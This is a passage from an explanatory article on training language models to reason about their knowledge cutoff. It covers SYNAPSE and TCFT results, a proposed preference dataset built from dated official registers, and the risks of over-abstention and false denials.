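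Most of SYNAPSE's gain came from questions about consequences, whose answers weren't in the supplied facts. The methods that only put facts in the prompt abstained on 44% of these questions, and the benchmark scored those abstentions as wrong. In a summary of a new rule, abstaining could be the better response. If a notice doesn't mention jobs, nobody can look up the rule's effect on employment there, and a model that answers anyway should at least mark its answer as an inference.

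The paper's most striking figure on abstention has a similar problem. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 72.53% of questions under more elaborate retrieval methods and answered only 17% correctly. Zheng and colleagues write in one passage that this happened even when the relevant facts were present, which would mean that the model ignored its evidence, but in another that these methods often failed to retrieve the facts. The same model answered 96% of single-fact questions when a simpler method placed the facts in its prompt. Failed retrieval therefore probably explains more of the result, in which case many of the abstentions were correct.

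On 258 questions that the models couldn't have answered, SYNAPSE raised abstention slightly for Llama (from 81% to 83%) and more for Gemma 3 4B (from 67% to 75%), but lowered it for OLMo 3 7B (from 77% to 66%). These figures include every abstention, whether or not the model gave the right reason, so the distinction between "no record" and "after my cutoff" remains untested.

The preference pairs were essential, at least for Llama. After training only on the news articles, it abstained on just 1.4% of unanswerable questions. The order of the training data mattered almost as much. Zheng and colleagues combined their pairs with general-purpose preference data in several ways, here with 150 facts:

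| Order | Correct answers about the events | Abstention on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Event pairs first, then general data | 86% | 70% |
| Both kinds, alternating at every step | 90% | 3% |
| Both kinds, in alternating blocks | 78% | 83% |

Elsewhere in the paper, the abstention rate for what appears to be the first setup is 83%. With either figure, a developer who looked only at accuracy would choose the model that almost never abstains.

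### Judging a claim against a date

A preference pair shows a model which answer is better but not why. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) train models on the explanation instead. They built their method, Temporal Critique Fine-Tuning (TCFT), for a different problem, which is that models asked to reason from an earlier date often use what they learned about later years. For example, an analyst testing an investment strategy on data from 2015 needs a model to reason as if it were 2015, but a model asked to describe Twitter as of May 2015 may mention that Elon Musk bought it.

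That statement is true, and it would be a valid answer for 2023. Ding and colleagues therefore treat validity as a relation between an answer and a date:

Valid(answer | question, date) ≠ Valid(answer | question).

Training a model to copy good answers can't teach this relation directly, because the training examples don't include bad answers or show what makes them bad. TCFT trains the model to take a question, a cutoff date and a candidate answer, then write a short critique followed by a verdict of right or wrong. GPT-5.4 wrote the critiques used for training. The trained model answers questions without writing a critique first.

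The instructions to GPT-5.4 allow an answer dated before an event to state that the event was scheduled, planned or expected, but not that it happened. In one example, a model answering as of January 1, 2020, wrote that the Olympic torch relay "began on March 26, 2020". The critique marks this as wrong because only the plan was known in January. Organizers later postponed the Games, so the relay didn't start that day. An AI assistant makes the same mistake when it reports a policy's planned start as fact.

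Ding and colleagues tested two Qwen 2.5 models on two tasks. In the first, the models had to give the date of an unexpected event that happened after the stated cutoff. In the second, they wrote lists of facts about a topic. Leakage is the share of answers or facts that used knowledge from after the cutoff.

| Training | Dates, 7B model | Facts, 7B model | Dates, 14B model | Facts, 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
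| None | 76.8% | 21.8% | 69.8% | 23.3% |
| Copying valid answers | 35.5% | 20.8% | 20.8% | 16.3% |
| TCFT | 0.8% | 14.0% | 5.8% | 11.8% |

Averaged over the two tasks, leakage fell by 41.89 points in the smaller model and 37.79 in the larger one, but most of each reduction comes from the date task. "I don't know" was always an acceptable answer in that task, so a model that declined every question would have had no leakage. The list task is a better guide to how the models would write a summary. Leakage in the lists fell by only 8 to 12 points, but the share of accurate facts rose by about 4 points in both models, so they weren't just writing less. When the researchers replaced the critiques with ones that checked only whether facts were true, leakage in the smaller model's lists returned to its original level.

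An assistant asked about last month's regulation has the opposite problem because it knows too little about the later period. A developer who copied TCFT unchanged might even teach the assistant to reject search results because they are newer than its training data. In a policy summary, the assistant needs to compare each claim with the date of its supporting evidence, which may be a page published this morning.

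### A training set from official registers

A developer could combine these methods into a training set about real rules and agencies. The following design does so, but none of these research teams has built or tested it.

The examples would be built from dated official registers, such as the US Federal Register and the Official Journal of the European Union. A typical entry gives the issuing body, the publication date, the type of action and any start date. Software could link the entries for each rule into a timeline and work out what could have been known from the documents available on a given day.

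Next, the developer would ask the model each question several times without documents, as Kaplan and colleagues did, to find out which facts it can recall. The preferred answers would never give an unfamiliar fact from memory. Such facts would appear in a supplied document, which the model would learn to cite. For the same reason, the developer should skip SYNAPSE's first stage. Articles about fictional orders from a real agency could interfere with the model's recall of real orders, much as Bergadena did with Milan, and the model might later repeat the fictional ones to users.

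Each rule would then appear with different evidence, so that the right answer changes while the question stays the same:

| Evidence | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| The latest notice is in the context | States the rule's status and cites the notice | Declines to answer |
| Only an early notice is in the context | Gives the planned start date as a plan | States that the rule took effect |
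| No document, but the model knows the rule | Recalls it and states how recent the information is | Gives the old status as current |
| No document, and no memory of a rule from a well-covered period | Reports no record of the rule | Invents its contents or denies that it exists |
| No document, and the rule is dated after the cutoff | Neither confirms nor denies it, and suggests a search | Invents its contents or denies that it exists |

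In the fourth row, the model could add a labeled hypothesis, as in SYNAPSE, but only if it can state the basis for it. For example, it could infer that "the Commerce Department handles export controls, so it would probably be responsible." A likely start date would be filler even with a label, because the model has no basis for it.

Here is a full preference pair for the third row, using the AI Diffusion Rule and an imaginary model with older training data:

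| Part of the example | Content |
|---|---|
| Today's date | December 5, 2026 |
| End of the training data | March 2025 |
| Documents and search | None |
| Question | Do companies have to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule? |
| Preferred answer | "I recall that the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 and told companies to comply from May 15, 2025. My training data ends in March 2025, so I don't know whether that requirement took effect or whether the department has since changed or withdrawn the rule. The Federal Register is a good place to check." |
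| Rejected answer | "Yes. The Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, and companies have had to comply with it since May 15, 2025." |

Both answers contain the same recalled facts, so the model has to learn from how they treat the May date. The rejected answer is false, because Commerce rescinded the rule that month. But it would deserve rejection even if the requirement had started on time, since a model with data up to March couldn't have known that it would. The label depends on the basis for the claim, which rewards for truth don't measure. The set should include many rules that started on schedule, with preferred answers in the same form, because otherwise the model might learn that scheduled rules usually fail.

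The preferred answer is also much longer than the rejected one. If that were true of most pairs, the model could lower its loss just by writing more. Pairs that include the document would help correct this, because their best answer is often a single sentence with a citation.

The developer could start with SYNAPSE's mixture, in which half of the preference data was general-purpose and 40% of the event pairs trained the model to abstain. Raising the share of abstention pairs from 10% to 50% increased abstention by nearly 53% and reduced accuracy by about 6%. The developer could also add SEAT's penalty or self-distillation to protect the model's existing knowledge.

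### What could go wrong

The most serious risk is that the model learns to deny real events, as ChatGPT and Perplexity denied Maduro's capture. If every unfamiliar order in the training set is invented, the model may learn to treat unfamiliar orders as invented. The set needs real orders from after the cutoff too, with the same preferred answer for both kinds, because the model cannot tell them apart. The invented orders also need ordinary names, or the model might just learn to treat unusual names as a sign of invention.

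Reusing data from some research on cutoffs would make this problem worse. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked models to act as if their knowledge ended before a known historical event, then asked whether the event had ever occurred. Their benchmark scores "No" as correct. That is reasonable for testing whether a model can ignore what it knows, but an assistant trained on those answers would learn to deny events when it merely lacks information about them. One of their prompts is safer to reuse because it has the model state its cutoff and recall relevant dated facts before answering. This prompt raised Llama 3.3 70B's average success rate from 72% to 90%. The preferred answer about the AI Diffusion Rule contains similar information.

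Labels also become outdated. "This postdates my training data" is correct for one model but may be wrong for its successor, which would then decline questions it could answer. A developer should store the dated evidence and generate the answers again for each model. The computing time looks manageable. For 542 facts, Zheng and colleagues needed about 18 hours to generate SYNAPSE's data and eight hours to train on two H100 chips. Choosing the cutoff date is harder. SYNAPSE uses a sharp cutoff at December 2035, while a real model's knowledge fades over months. For rules from those months, the preferred answer should state that the model's information is incomplete, even when the model recalls something.

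The training may also not carry over to situations unlike the examples. TCFT kept leakage low when its developers changed the wording or position of the date instruction, but they list law among the areas they haven't tested. SYNAPSE's events are mostly disasters and sports, and its models have only 4 to 8 billion parameters. A model trained on the Federal Register might handle federal rules well and still guess about a court ruling or a city ordinance, which go through different stages and are published in different places. To find out, researchers would need to keep some agencies, countries and document types out of the training set, then test the model on those and count false denials separately from inventions.
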